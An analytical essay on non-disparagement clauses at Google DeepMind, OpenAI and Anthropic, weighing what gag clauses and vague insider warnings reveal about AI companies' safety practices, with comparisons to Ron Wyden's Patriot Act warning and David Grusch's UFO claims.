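On 21 October 2026 the BBC published an interview with Sofia Liguori, who had just resigned after three years as a research engineer at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. She objected to Google's growing work with the American and Israeli militaries. She told the BBC that "in principle" she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life, but she criticised it anyway.

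Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, had left earlier that month, also over military work. On the day of Liguori's interview, he posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures, which are reports the law protects even when a contract forbids them. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that he had raised the clause with Google in a formal disclosure in September and that, by his account, nothing changed.

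Liguori's interview led other British staff to read their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform, where several posted a "1984" emoji, a reference to George Orwell's novel about a state that controls what people may say. Two employees then spoke anonymously to The Washington Post, which also reviewed a contract. On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently removed the restriction on former employees from its terms for new hires.

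Google left existing contracts unchanged and did not say whether it would amend them, as employees wanted. *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), from the Polish technology site Spider's Web, explained their reason, which was that an employer's assurance that it does not intend to use a term does not remove the term from the contract. Managers change, and a later one may not feel bound by an internal message. Some of OpenAI's release emails had left people in the same position in 2024.

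The change covers new hires, who have not yet seen anything at Google, but leaves current employees, who have, under the old clause. This may look suspicious, but it could have an innocent explanation, since a company can rewrite a template in an afternoon, while amending signed contracts requires paperwork for every employee. However, OpenAI wrote to its former staff within a week of the first report, so the paperwork is a weak excuse for leaving the clause in place for long.

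### The argument from gag to guilt

Two days after the Post's article, The A.V. Club's *Google DeepMind researchers want out of NDA to discuss AI risks* said that the contracts stopped DeepMind's staff from "sharing what they know about the dangers of AI". It added that the risks these employees wanted to warn about were getting harder to ignore. But the clause only forbids criticism of Google, and the article didn't explain why a ban on criticism would mean that the staff knew of hidden dangers.

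Written out in full, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A company stops its staff from criticising it only if it expects damaging criticism.
2. At an AI company, the most damaging criticism would concern safety.
3. A company expects criticism of its safety only if it has serious failings to hide.
4. So an AI company with a gag clause probably has serious safety failings that it is hiding.

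The argument has some force. Companies do use contracts to hide misconduct, as employer reviews on Glassdoor suggest, and a gag clause has some downside for the company, even if only embarrassment when it becomes public. But each of the argument's three premises is much weaker than it looks.

#### Whether companies gag only when they expect trouble

A lawyer may put a non-disparagement clause in a severance agreement as a precaution, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. The clause takes little effort to add and might prevent a dispute later. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces American labour law, ruled against McLaren Macomb, a Michigan hospital that had offered severance pay to 11 workers it was permanently laying off, on condition that they promised not to disparage it or reveal the agreement's terms. The clause is very weak evidence that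 the hospital was hiding wrongdoing involving its patients.

How common gag clauses are matters a great deal, but figures for NDAs don't show how common they are, because an NDA need not forbid criticism. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described nondisclosure as standard at many technology companies, but some OpenAI employees objected to having their shares tied to a promise not to disparage the company.

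Timing is also a problem for the premise. OpenAI was asking people not to criticise it by 2017, when it was a small nonprofit laboratory, five years before it released ChatGPT. Its lawyers could not have been worried then about the neglect that Leike described in 2024. At most, the company's later failings could explain why it kept the clause, and inertia explains that about as well.

The gag clause would be stronger evidence against OpenAI if the company had gagged only people who knew something bad, but the known exceptions don't fit that pattern. OpenAI never offered the agreement to Geoffrey Irving, which Piper, in the discussion under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, took as some reason to think that the company had not imposed it uniformly. Irving is a safety researcher, and a company trying to silence its safety critics would probably not have left him out.

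The pressure OpenAI put on people in 2024 to sign its release is better evidence that it badly wanted their signatures. But the release also waived legal claims, and OpenAI may have mainly wanted that waiver, with the gag as an extra. Outsiders cannot tell which mattered more to the company, because it asked for both with one signature.

#### Whether the criticism would concern safety

A clause that bans all disparagement covers the complaints former employees make about pay, bullying, harassment, incompetent managers and broken promises about promotion. In the spring of 2024 OpenAI's leaders also worried that Altman's former colleagues might speak about his candour, because the board had fired him six months earlier for not being "consistently candid".

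Liguori, for example, worked on routing electricity through power grids, not on weapons. She says she learned about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to Israel's government, when Google fired American employees for protesting against it. *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* (HR NEWS) reports that she distinguished her resignation from those over a future superintelligence. She saw the danger in "a specific human choice", and she thought that talk of "rogue" models lets company leaders escape blame for what they are doing now.

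The first person to draw wide attention to DeepMind's clause wanted to comment on facts that were already public. She had helped organise a demonstration outside the office in February 2026, while still an employee. The clause threatened her freedom to criticise Google, but it was not hiding anything about how DeepMind's models behave. Someone who inferred a secret safety failing from her contract would have been wrong about what she wanted to say.

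Her objection is still about safety in a broad sense, since an AI system that helps soldiers choose targets can kill people. Kirsch also raised both subjects, telling the BBC that Google's oversight was too weak for military and classified uses and for the safe development of superintelligence in the future, according to Știrile ProTV's *Val de demisii la Google din cauza contractelor militare pentru inteligența artificială*. A supporter of the premise could reasonably count many kinds of objection at an AI company as safety concerns, but using the word that broadly makes the conclusion less alarming. Anyone could have learned from the newspapers that Google has made military contracts that some of its researchers consider unsafe.

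#### Whether only careless companies fear criticism of their safety

A false accusation can damage a company, so even a careful company may want a gag clause, particularly if it employs people who disagree with its whole purpose. Some AI researchers think nobody should build systems much more capable than today's. After leaving a company, those researchers could sincerely call it reckless, however thorough its tests were.

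Employees can also be wrong. Spider's Web, though sympathetic to DeepMind's staff, noted that criticising an employer does not make someone impartial. A critic may misjudge the risks, know only part of the company's situation, or simply disagree with a lawful decision.

Careful and careless companies would both like to have a gag clause, but a careless company has more reason to rely on one. A careful company can also protect itself from a false accusation by publishing its test results or letting outsiders inspect its work, and those options are less attractive to a company with bad results. The clause is therefore some evidence of carelessness, though this argument doesn't show how much.

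### Why unusual terms can count for more

A gag clause cannot be strong evidence of serious safety failings if it is also common among AI companies without them. Suppose 40% of those companies use an ordinary non-disparagement clause. Even if every company with serious failings used one, the clause would be only 2.5 times as likely at a company with such failings as at one without (a likelihood ratio of 1/0.4). If only 2% of companies without serious failings threaten to cancel vested equity, that threat could be up to 50 times as likely at a company with them.

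The threat's rarity sets an upper limit on the ratio, but the actual ratio also depends on how often careless companies make the threat. If 2% of them do, the same share as among careful companies, the threat is not evidence of carelessness. The table uses illustrative figures between these extremes and starts from a 10% probability that the company has a serious failing.

| Term | Probability if there is a serious failing | Probability if there is none | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a failing afterwards |
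|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary non-disparagement clause | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 12% |
| Clause backed by a threat to vested equity | 6% | 2% | 3 | 25% |

Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity, as OpenAI did, was "egregious and unusual". Companies commonly pay people extra for signing a severance agreement, but OpenAI offered departing employees only the equity they had already earned.

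Secrecy about the agreement itself is weaker evidence against the company. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* called it rare for exit agreements to bar people from disclosing that the agreement exists. But McLaren Macomb also required its laid-off workers to keep the terms confidential, and a lawyer might well add such a clause just to stop departing employees from comparing terms. OpenAI's version made silence easy to misread, but that does not show that the company intended it to.

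Even a threefold increase may be too high for the threat to equity. The threat might come from a harsh lawyer, or from a young company that copied aggressive terms from elsewhere, and neither has much to do with how the company tests its models. Someone who thinks companies that are ruthless towards staff are usually ruthless about safety too will choose a higher figure. No one can measure the figure, because there are too few AI companies and outsiders know too little about their contracts.

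### What the clause does show

OpenAI's clause might show that the company silenced critics, that its leaders' assurances are unreliable, or that its systems are dangerous, but it supports these conclusions to very different degrees. Much of the disagreement over the clause disappears if people say which conclusion they are drawing.

#### Silenced critics

The evidence that departing OpenAI employees held back criticism is very strong, because the contract forbade it and most of them signed. This conclusion doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives. Even if a lawyer added the clause out of habit, people who keep their promises would have obeyed it.

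It is less certain how much criticism the clause held back, because some people who signed may hardly have felt bound by it. OpenAI partially tested this in May 2024 when it released former employees from the clause. If the clause had been holding back a great deal of criticism, much of it should then have come out. Some did, as in April 2025, when twelve former employees asked a federal court to hear them in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, who accused the company of betraying its nonprofit mission. They included Hilton, who had been under the clause, and Kokotajlo and Gretchen Krueger, who had not. But twelve is few compared with the 500 or more people who might have signed, even if others spoke elsewhere.

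This suggests that the clause was one of several restraints, as Barnes had argued, though it does not prove that the other signatories were content.

#### Unreliable assurances

The clause and OpenAI's explanations for it are also fairly strong evidence that listeners should be cautious about what the company's leaders say. Besides claiming ignorance, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. That was true as far as anyone knows, but it left out the threat to stop people from selling it. When Vox asked whether OpenAI had used or planned to use this tactic against people who refused to sign, a spokesperson answered that former employees had been able to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work", which did not answer the question.

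If Altman knew about the threat, his statement misled his staff and the public. If he did not, he had signed a harsh policy towards his own employees without noticing it, while leading a company that hoped to manage the most dangerous technology in history. The second possibility may be more worrying for safety, though missing a clause in a corporate document is very different from missing a fault in a model.

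Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, drew a much broader conclusion in the April 2025 court filing. He declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the agreements. From this he inferred that Altman was probably lying about other important matters, including OpenAI's commitment to its charter, which promised to put safety research first and avoid a dangerous race. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, notes that Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor. But he told her that a large part of his savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose money if Musk won.

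His inference has some merit, since people who mislead others about one thing are more likely to mislead them about another. But someone may lie to avoid embarrassment and still be sincere about a charter. If Altman did lie, that is a reason to check what he says about safety, but it doesn't show which of his statements about safety are false.

A simple model shows how this kind of distrust should affect a listener. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's safety tests are adequate, and the company then says that they are. A reliable company would say so only if it were true, while an unreliable one would say so either way. If the listener thinks there is an 80% chance that the company is reliable, the assurance raises the probability of adequate tests to 83%. If the listener thinks there is only a 50% chance that the company is reliable, the probability rises to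 67%. If the listener does not trust the company at all, the probability stays at 50%.

So a broken assurance takes away a reason to feel safe, but it does not take the listener below where they started. OpenAI told the senators in July 2024 that it was "dedicated to implementing rigorous safety protocols at every stage". After the events of May, a sensible reader would give that sentence little weight and look for tests by outsiders. Concluding that the protocols were bad would need evidence about the protocols. (The model assumes that dishonest companies are no more dangerous than honest ones to begin with. Anyone who doubts that should move somewhat further towards suspicion.)

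#### Dangerous systems

The clause is only weak evidence that OpenAI's systems were dangerous. It contains no information about any model, and OpenAI used it both before and after it had models that many people worried about. Google DeepMind had a lifetime clause for some British staff, and Anthropic has used non-disparagement terms with some employees, so the clauses do little to show which company is careless. They might be evidence about the whole industry, but there are many better sources for that.

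A more persuasive argument against the clause is that it makes future safety failings more likely, whatever it reveals about past ones. Criticism from former employees is one of the few outside checks on an AI company, and a company that removes it will find it easier to neglect safety. This is a good reason to oppose gag clauses, even at a company with an excellent record. How much a clause raises the risk would depend on how much the company listens to its critics when they are free to speak.

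One of the DeepMind employees said that if the clause was unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". The clause plausibly has that effect, but that may not be the reason for it. Nobody at Google may have thought about the clause for years until Liguori and Kirsch made them read it.

### Why people believed it

Leike's complaint and Piper's first report appeared on the same day. OpenAI answered Leike in general terms and kept its plans, but it answered Piper with an apology, a staff meeting and new contracts within a week. The gag clause persuaded people more easily than Leike's warning did, for reasons that have little to do with which mattered more.

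Piper had documents, and Vox published them. Readers could see the sentence that made vested equity conditional on signing, so they did not have to decide whether a former employee was bitter or a reporter was biased. Almost anyone can also see what is wrong with threatening to take back someone's pay unless they promise to keep quiet, whereas judging whether a safety team has enough compute takes expertise.

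Many people could also check the claim. Former OpenAI employees had received the same papers, and DeepMind's staff could read their own contracts. A false report about a standard contract is very risky because hundreds of people can contradict it, compared with perhaps six for an account of a meeting. Neither company denied that its clause existed.

OpenAI's quick retreat is still not good evidence of how the public felt about AI safety, because the company also needed to keep its employees. Current employees had just learned that their own equity might be at risk, and Vox reported that the news caused a firestorm inside the company. An equally well-documented report about skipped tests would not have threatened that equity.

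When a group of OpenAI insiders went public in June 2024, the clause became part of their accusation. According to The New York Times, as quoted by Platformer, they said that the company put profits and growth first in its race to build AGI, and that it had used hardball tactics, including the non-disparagement agreements, to stop workers from voicing concerns. Readers could confirm the second claim from published contracts but not the first, which may have gained credibility from appearing beside a claim they knew to be true. This is reasonable up to a point, since people who are right about one thing deserve more trust about another, but the contracts did not show how OpenAI weighed profit against safety.

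### Experiments on censorship

The clause may also have persuaded people simply because it was a form of censorship. In *The Effects of Censorship and Attractiveness of the Censor on Attitude Change*, Worchel and Arnold (1973) led students to believe that someone had censored a message on a disputed topic. The students became keener to hear the message, and their opinions tended to move towards its position even though they had heard none of its arguments.

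Worchel, Arnold and Baker (1975) followed this with a study at the University of North Carolina. In its best-known part, students who learned of a ban on a speech against mixed dormitories became more opposed to them.

The psychologists explained such results by reactance, the theory that people who lose a freedom want it back and value it more. On this theory, people who cannot hear a speech become more interested in it and more sympathetic to it because they are reacting to the ban, and their change of opinion has nothing to do with evidence. Another possible explanation is that the students took the ban as a sign that the speech was convincing, which would have been much the same reasoning as inferring safety failings from a gag clause.

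If a gag clause has the same effect as the speaker bans in the experiments, news of one should make people more sympathetic to the critics and more eager to hear them. That would fit the reaction in May 2024. But the students knew which side the banned speaker was on, while Vox readers had to imagine what criticism OpenAI's silent former staff would have made. The experiments also tested students on campus questions half a century ago. Psychologists have since failed to reproduce many small studies of persuasion, including the one on concrete wording, so the size of the effect today is unknown.

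If people do react like this, a gag clause is a poor way to protect a company's reputation once the public learns of the clause. That may help explain why OpenAI's gag clause came with a term requiring that the clause itself be kept secret.

### Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams

OpenAI says it never carried out its threat, and Google says it does not enforce its clause. Meta, which owns Facebook, did enforce one. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, left in 2017 with a severance agreement in which she promised not to disparage the company. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir that accused the company's executives of sexual harassment and of working with the Chinese government on censorship, among other things. Meta called the book a mixture of old news and false accusations.

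On 12 March, the day after publication, an emergency arbitrator sided with Meta and ordered Wynn-Williams to stop promoting the book and disparaging the company. The arbitrator based the order on what she had promised in her contract and did not decide whether her accusations were true. Her publisher had signed no such contract and kept selling the book.

*Careless People* sold about 60,000 copies in its first week and topped the New York Times bestseller list. Many commentators credited Meta's attempt to suppress it. They may be right, since nearly all of that week came after the order, and the legal fight gave newspapers that might have ignored another memoir about Facebook something to report. But a book full of scandal about famous executives could have sold very well anyway, and sales figures don't measure how many buyers believed it.

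Listeners learn more from a company enforcing a gag clause than from the clause itself. A company asks every departing employee to sign the same form before it knows what any of them will say. Meta knew what Wynn-Williams was saying when it went to arbitration, and it judged that stopping her was worth the bad publicity. That is good evidence that Meta thought her book would do damage, but weaker evidence that the book was accurate, because a company would also want to stop damaging lies.

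She also had a book of names, dates and conversations, which an insider with a vague warning lacks. Readers whom the order had made curious could buy it, and other people who had been present could contradict it. People who became curious about OpenAI's former staff in May 2024 mostly found the same few general statements that had been there before.

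## Warnings whose details came out later

The details behind one of those general statements came out within four days. Leike had complained that the Superalignment team was "struggling for compute". On 21 May 2024, Kahn (2024) reported on that complaint in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, drawing on about six people familiar with the team. In cases like this, we can compare a vague warning with the details behind it and ask which of the two changed people's minds.

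### Leike and the missing computing power

Kahn's sources said OpenAI had never given the team anything close to 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023. The company set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between. The sources said senior executives routinely rejected the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

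The sources' account fills in most of what Leike left out of his complaint about compute, and it is harsher than what he wrote. He said the team "sometimes" struggled to get compute, while the sources described steady refusal. The details were at least as serious as his warning implied, as one would expect if an NDA had kept him vague. They do not add support for his remark about safety culture.

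The report also rules out one innocent explanation, that the team had received its full share and wanted more. It doesn't quite prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because nobody had defined the promise. OpenAI had pledged the 20% "over the next four years", and one source said the team never learned whether this meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of it in the fourth. An allocation far below 20% is consistent with the second and third readings. By May 2024, ten months in, the team should have had about 4% under the second, while 1% or 2% would have been on schedule under the third.

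The six accounts are also weaker evidence than six independent ones would be, because the team had about 25 members, who presumably talked to each other often, and Leike himself could have been one of the six. The sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs, their equity or both. Five backed Leike's account and said the shortage got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, when the team lost Sutskever's influence, but one said it had existed from the start. That disagreement is mildly reassuring, since people who had agreed on a story beforehand would probably have agreed on when the shortage began.

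Nobody polled the public before and after either event, so we can only guess at the effect on opinion. Leike's posts made headlines and drew a public reply from Altman and Brockman. But when five senators wrote to Altman two months later, their first question was about the 20% pledge, the part of the complaint with a number attached, and not about "shiny products". They could have asked it without Kahn's report, because the pledge was public.

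Kokotajlo took longer to give details. In August 2024, he gave Goldman his count of departures and told him of a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of AGI. He also said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what researchers could publish. He admitted that he couldn't speak for everyone who had left and hadn't seen what the leadership did behind the scenes.

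Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, resigned that October and gave constraints on publishing as one of his reasons. This supports part of Kokotajlo's account, though the two worked on related subjects and may have influenced each other. The details that came out look like an accumulation of smaller grievances, not a scandal, as one would expect from a warning based on general judgement.

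### "Not consistently candid"

The best-known vague accusation in the AI industry came from OpenAI's board. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the board to do its job. The announcement did not identify any statement he had made or fact he had withheld.

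The directors had much more than this. *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records Sutskever's sworn testimony on 1 October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever, who was on the board in 2023, said he had sent its three independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman. It began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make" the board's discussions "disappear".

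A gag clause does not explain the board's vagueness. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, so publishing them would have pointed to her just as she was taking over as interim chief executive. Legal advice may also have mattered. Witnesses at the 2026 trial said the board had followed bad advice, although experts blamed poor governance instead, according to *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026).

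The announcement failed almost at once. Brockman resigned within hours, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow. Sutskever testified that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. He signed their letter himself, later explaining that he wanted to stop the company from being destroyed. Altman was back within five days. Without details, some outsiders guessed that the board had seen a frightening technical breakthrough. Others concluded that it had no good reason, and Fortune (2024) wrote that the firing had made Altman look like the victim of "clumsy amateurs".

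#### What Toner added

Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, gave examples on a podcast in May 2024, six months after the firing. She said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's Startup Fund. She also said he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions, and had lied to other directors to get her removed after she published a paper he disliked. She said there were more examples she couldn't share.

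The Twitter example is the most memorable but one of the weaker ones. OpenAI had reportedly treated ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, and developers had been able to use its underlying model since March 2022, so executives may not have thought the release worth a message to the board. The claim about safety processes would be much more serious, but she did not say which process Altman had misdescribed.

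In a statement quoted by Slashdot, Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, replied that an independent review had found the firing "was not based on concerns regarding product safety or security". This is strong evidence against the theory that a frightening breakthrough led to the firing. It doesn't contradict Toner, because a board can fire a chief executive for being unreliable about safety without believing any particular product is dangerous.

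#### The memo under questioning

The deposition gives a rare view of what a vague accusation may rest on. The memo was long and detailed, and Sutskever said he had been "pretty careful" with it. But when OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, took him through it page by page, much of it turned out to depend on one person.

The memo said that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Lightcap, the chief operating officer, and he did not check it with Lightcap. Murati had also told him that another company had essentially fired Brockman, and he never asked Brockman about it. Eddy asked him why he had not spoken to the people the memo named, and he answered, "It didn't occur to me."

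One passage did concern safety. It accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether Kwon thought the GPT-4 Turbo model had to go through the deployment safety board, which reviews models before release. Sutskever had not asked Kwon. He did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to, though he said he had thought he knew at the time.

Fifty-two pages that rely mainly on one source are much weaker evidence than the same number drawn from ten, however specific they are. Sutskever seems to have drawn the same lesson. He said he had not learned anything that reversed his view, but he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and now regarded second-hand knowledge as a reason to investigate further.

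Murati then gave her own account under oath, saying in recorded testimony played in May 2026 that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite to another" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Her testimony is stronger evidence than Sutskever's account of what she said, but it does not add a second witness. Toner's evidence adds more, because she had dealt with Altman as a director. She told the court there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern involving his honesty and resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026).

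Altman denied deceiving the board and attributed some of the trouble to "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The Daily Journal reported that, when asked about the phrase "consistently candid", he doubted it was the full reason for his dismissal and pointed out that "they asked me to come back the next morning". That is a fair point about how firmly the directors held to their decision, but it has less bearing on whether they were right, since by then they were facing the possible collapse of the company.

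An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Those claims concerned OpenAI's founding mission, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had been candid with his board in 2023.

In this case the details helped the accusers more than the warning had. The bare phrase turned most of the staff against the board. Toner's examples made the firing look more reasonable to at least some of the press, and by 2026 former colleagues were repeating parts of the charge in court. But the fight over who would run OpenAI had ended in November 2023, when the public had heard only the phrase. Some people had inferred from the board's vagueness that it had nothing to back up the charge, which was wrong, and others that it was hiding something terrifying, which seems to have been wrong too.

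### Withholding the evidence and withholding the claim

The directors could have named the Startup Fund in their first statement without exposing Murati or publishing any screenshots. A person can say what they believe without revealing how they know it. The directors withheld their claims as well as their evidence, so they indicated that something was wrong but didn't say what.

In the summer of 2024, about six weeks after OpenAI's exit agreements became public, Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers post, wrote that Anthropic had used similar ones. He was not an Anthropic employee, but he said he was confident "on the basis of private information I can't share". He gave no document, name or date, so readers could not assess his evidence.

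But his claim was specific. He said that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, that the agreements were themselves confidential, and that at least one person had been offered a significant financial incentive to sign. He limited the accusation by adding that he did not know of Anthropic withholding vested equity, as OpenAI had threatened to do.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, could therefore answer it point by point. He wrote that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity, but had included standard non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had decided that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June. Anyone who had signed was now free to disclose it, and the company would not enforce the terms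 against people who raised safety concerns. He regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear on this point".

Habryka objected to the word "unclear". He said the agreements he had seen unambiguously forbade people to mention the agreements' existence. A former employee who had left in 2022 then said his own agreement had been "very explicit" that he could not discuss its existence or terms. Anthropic had since released him from it. He did not think he was the person Habryka had in mind, so his was probably a second case. Anthropic replied that it was not denying that it had ever offered a confidential agreement.

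Readers thus got substantial confirmation of a claim they could not check at first, and Habryka never had to reveal his source. But another former employee, who had left in 2023, reported that he had not been offered such an agreement, and the man who confirmed the secrecy said he did not think Anthropic had acted that badly. Someone who had obtained two severance templates for his own start-up found both clauses in each, which suggests that lawyers may include them routinely. Habryka was right about what the contracts said, but readers could still disagree about how much it mattered.

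Even a specific claim needs someone with the right knowledge to test it. A current Anthropic employee reread his contract and found nothing like what Habryka described. But another participant pointed out that current OpenAI employees would not have seen that company's exit agreement either, because OpenAI presented it only when people left.

The audience was small, and nobody measured how its opinion changed. Some people in the discussion said they were disappointed by Habryka's claim before Anthropic had answered it. They already knew about OpenAI's agreements and mostly knew Habryka, so the claim and the speaker seemed credible to them. McCandlish's answer settled the facts for a wider group. If his dates are right, the public accusation brought Anthropic's contract changes into the open but did not cause them.

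Leike could also have stated his claim without the evidence, for example by saying "OpenAI's leaders refused most of my team's requests for extra compute." OpenAI would have had to confirm it, deny it or visibly avoid it. But his NDA may well have covered that sentence, whereas no contract with Anthropic seems to have bound Habryka. A strict duty of confidentiality can forbid the claim as well as the evidence, and then the speaker can only hint.

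### Ron Wyden and the secret interpretation

People in government gave such hints long before people at AI companies did. On 26 May 2011 the US Senate was debating whether to extend parts of the Patriot Act, a surveillance and counter-terrorism law that Congress passed after the September 2001 attacks. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator on the Intelligence Committee, warned that when Americans found out how their government had secretly interpreted the law, "they will be stunned and they will be angry."

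Wyden had read the classified interpretation but could not describe it. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate, so he probably would not have gone to prison for explaining it on the Senate floor. But the Senate's rules forbade it, and he could have lost his committee seat and with it his access to the secrets he was trying to oversee.

His warning falls between Habryka's and the board's in how much it revealed. He said that a secret interpretation existed and named the law it concerned, but did not say what the government was doing under it. That was enough for The New York Times and the American Civil Liberties Union to sue for the interpretation later in the year, but the Senate still voted 72 to 23 to extend the law on the day he spoke.

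At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden instead asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden could not correct him in public, but he now had a definite statement from someone who knew the answer, which could later be shown to be false.

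In June, The Guardian published a secret court order that made the telephone company Verizon hand over records of its customers' calls every day. The order was among the secret documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had given to journalists. The records covered numbers, times and durations but not what people said. The law allowed the government to demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. A secret court had accepted that practically everyone's records were relevant, because investigators could not tell in advance which ones they would need. Clapper apologised for an answer he called "clearly erroneous".

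Wyden was right that the government had a secret interpretation, and that it was much broader than the public would have guessed. His prediction that people would be angry was less accurate at first. In the days after the leak, 56% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that it was acceptable for the NSA to track phone records to investigate terrorism. As more documents came out, Pew found that approval of the government's collection of phone and internet data fell from 50% in July 2013 to 40% in January 2014, while disapproval rose from 44% to 53%.

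In July 2013 the House of Representatives also came within 12 votes of cutting off the programme's funding, and in 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records under the law. Wyden's colleagues had ignored his warning for two years. They acted only after someone else leaked documents, and that person faced criminal charges for doing so. The warning may still have helped after the leak, because it showed that a senator had objected long before and made the concern harder to dismiss as hindsight.

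### David Grusch and the recovered craft

People who defend vague warnings like to cite Wyden's case. David Grusch's case is more awkward for them, because he resembled Wyden in several ways. He was a former Air Force intelligence officer who had worked on a Pentagon task force on unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP), the official term for UFOs. In June 2023 he said publicly that the US government had recovered craft of non-human origin. In July he told a congressional committee under oath about a "multi-decade UAP crash retrieval and reverse-engineering program".

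Grusch stated his claim but withheld his evidence. He said classification rules prevented him from giving names and locations in public, and offered to provide them to members of Congress in a secure room. He had not seen any craft himself. He said he had interviewed more than 40 witnesses over four years, and that officials had refused him access to the programme.

Two official decisions made his account look better supported than it was. The Pentagon's security reviewers had cleared his public statements, but they check whether a text reveals secrets, not whether it is true. An inspector general had also found one of his complaints "credible and urgent". His former lawyers explained that this finding was about whether officials had improperly kept information from Congress. It did not confirm that the information concerned alien craft.

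The Pentagon office that handles such reports published a historical review in March 2024. The office had interviewed about 30 people and found no evidence that the government or any company possessed extraterrestrial technology. It concluded that the stories came largely from a group of people repeating them to one another, and that some witnesses had mistaken real secret programmes for alien ones. Grusch's supporters reply that the Pentagon was investigating itself. They have a point. A department hiding such a programme would also deny it, so the denial alone is weak evidence.

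It is more telling that, more than three years after Grusch spoke, nobody has publicly produced a craft, a fragment or a document that outside experts have confirmed. A 2022 law let people report such programmes to the Pentagon office or to Congress despite any secrecy agreement. In 2025 Grusch became an adviser to a congressman pursuing the subject. His central claim remains unconfirmed, and very few scientists believe it.

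Unlike Wyden, Grusch got a strong response to the warning itself. He testified at a crowded hearing within two months, and senators of both parties backed a bill to collect and publish the government's UFO records, although Congress dropped most of it in December 2023. Interest in UFOs had been rising for years, which explains part of the response. But his claim was also far more exciting than anything in Wyden's speech, and better support is unlikely to explain why it drew more attention.

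Grusch's case also shows that even a specific claim can be hard to settle. Habryka's claim could be settled because Anthropic had decided to let people talk, and a former employee could contradict the company's wording. If Grusch's claim is true, the people who could confirm it are still keeping the secret, and if it is false, there are no such people. Outsiders may struggle to tell these two situations apart for a long time.

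### Why these cases give no accuracy rate

Habryka and Wyden were right about the facts they asserted, Leike was right about compute, several witnesses support the board, and only Grusch's claims remain unconfirmed. It would be a serious mistake to infer from these cases that 80% of vague warnings are accurate, because people are more likely to remember warnings that were later confirmed. They remember Wyden's speech because Snowden's documents bore it out. If Snowden had kept quiet, it would have been forgotten like thousands of other speeches, whether or not it was true.

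A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose insiders give 100 vague warnings of a serious failing, and 30 of them are true. Details emerge for only 15 of the true ones, because leaks and lawsuits are uncommon. They emerge for only 5 of the 70 false ones, because it is hard to prove that nothing happened and few people try. Of the 20 warnings that anyone can judge, 15 were true, so the warnings appear to be 75% accurate when the real figure is 30%. An observer who knew about all 100 warnings but could judge only these 20 should conclude that between 15% and 95% were true, a range so wide that it is nearly useless.

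The bias could also run the other way, because a company with a serious failing has more reason to hide it, so true warnings might stay unresolved more often than false ones. Whether details come out seems to depend a good deal on chance. Snowden happened to have access to the right files, and Sutskever might never have answered questions about his memo in public if Musk hadn't sued.

A fair count would have to start with the warnings, not the scandals. Researchers could choose a list of AI companies and a start date, then collect every public statement since that date in which someone leaving one of the companies criticised its approach to safety, including statements that nobody reported on at the time. Most of these would be dull, but leaving out the dull ones would repeat the mistake of starting with the scandals.

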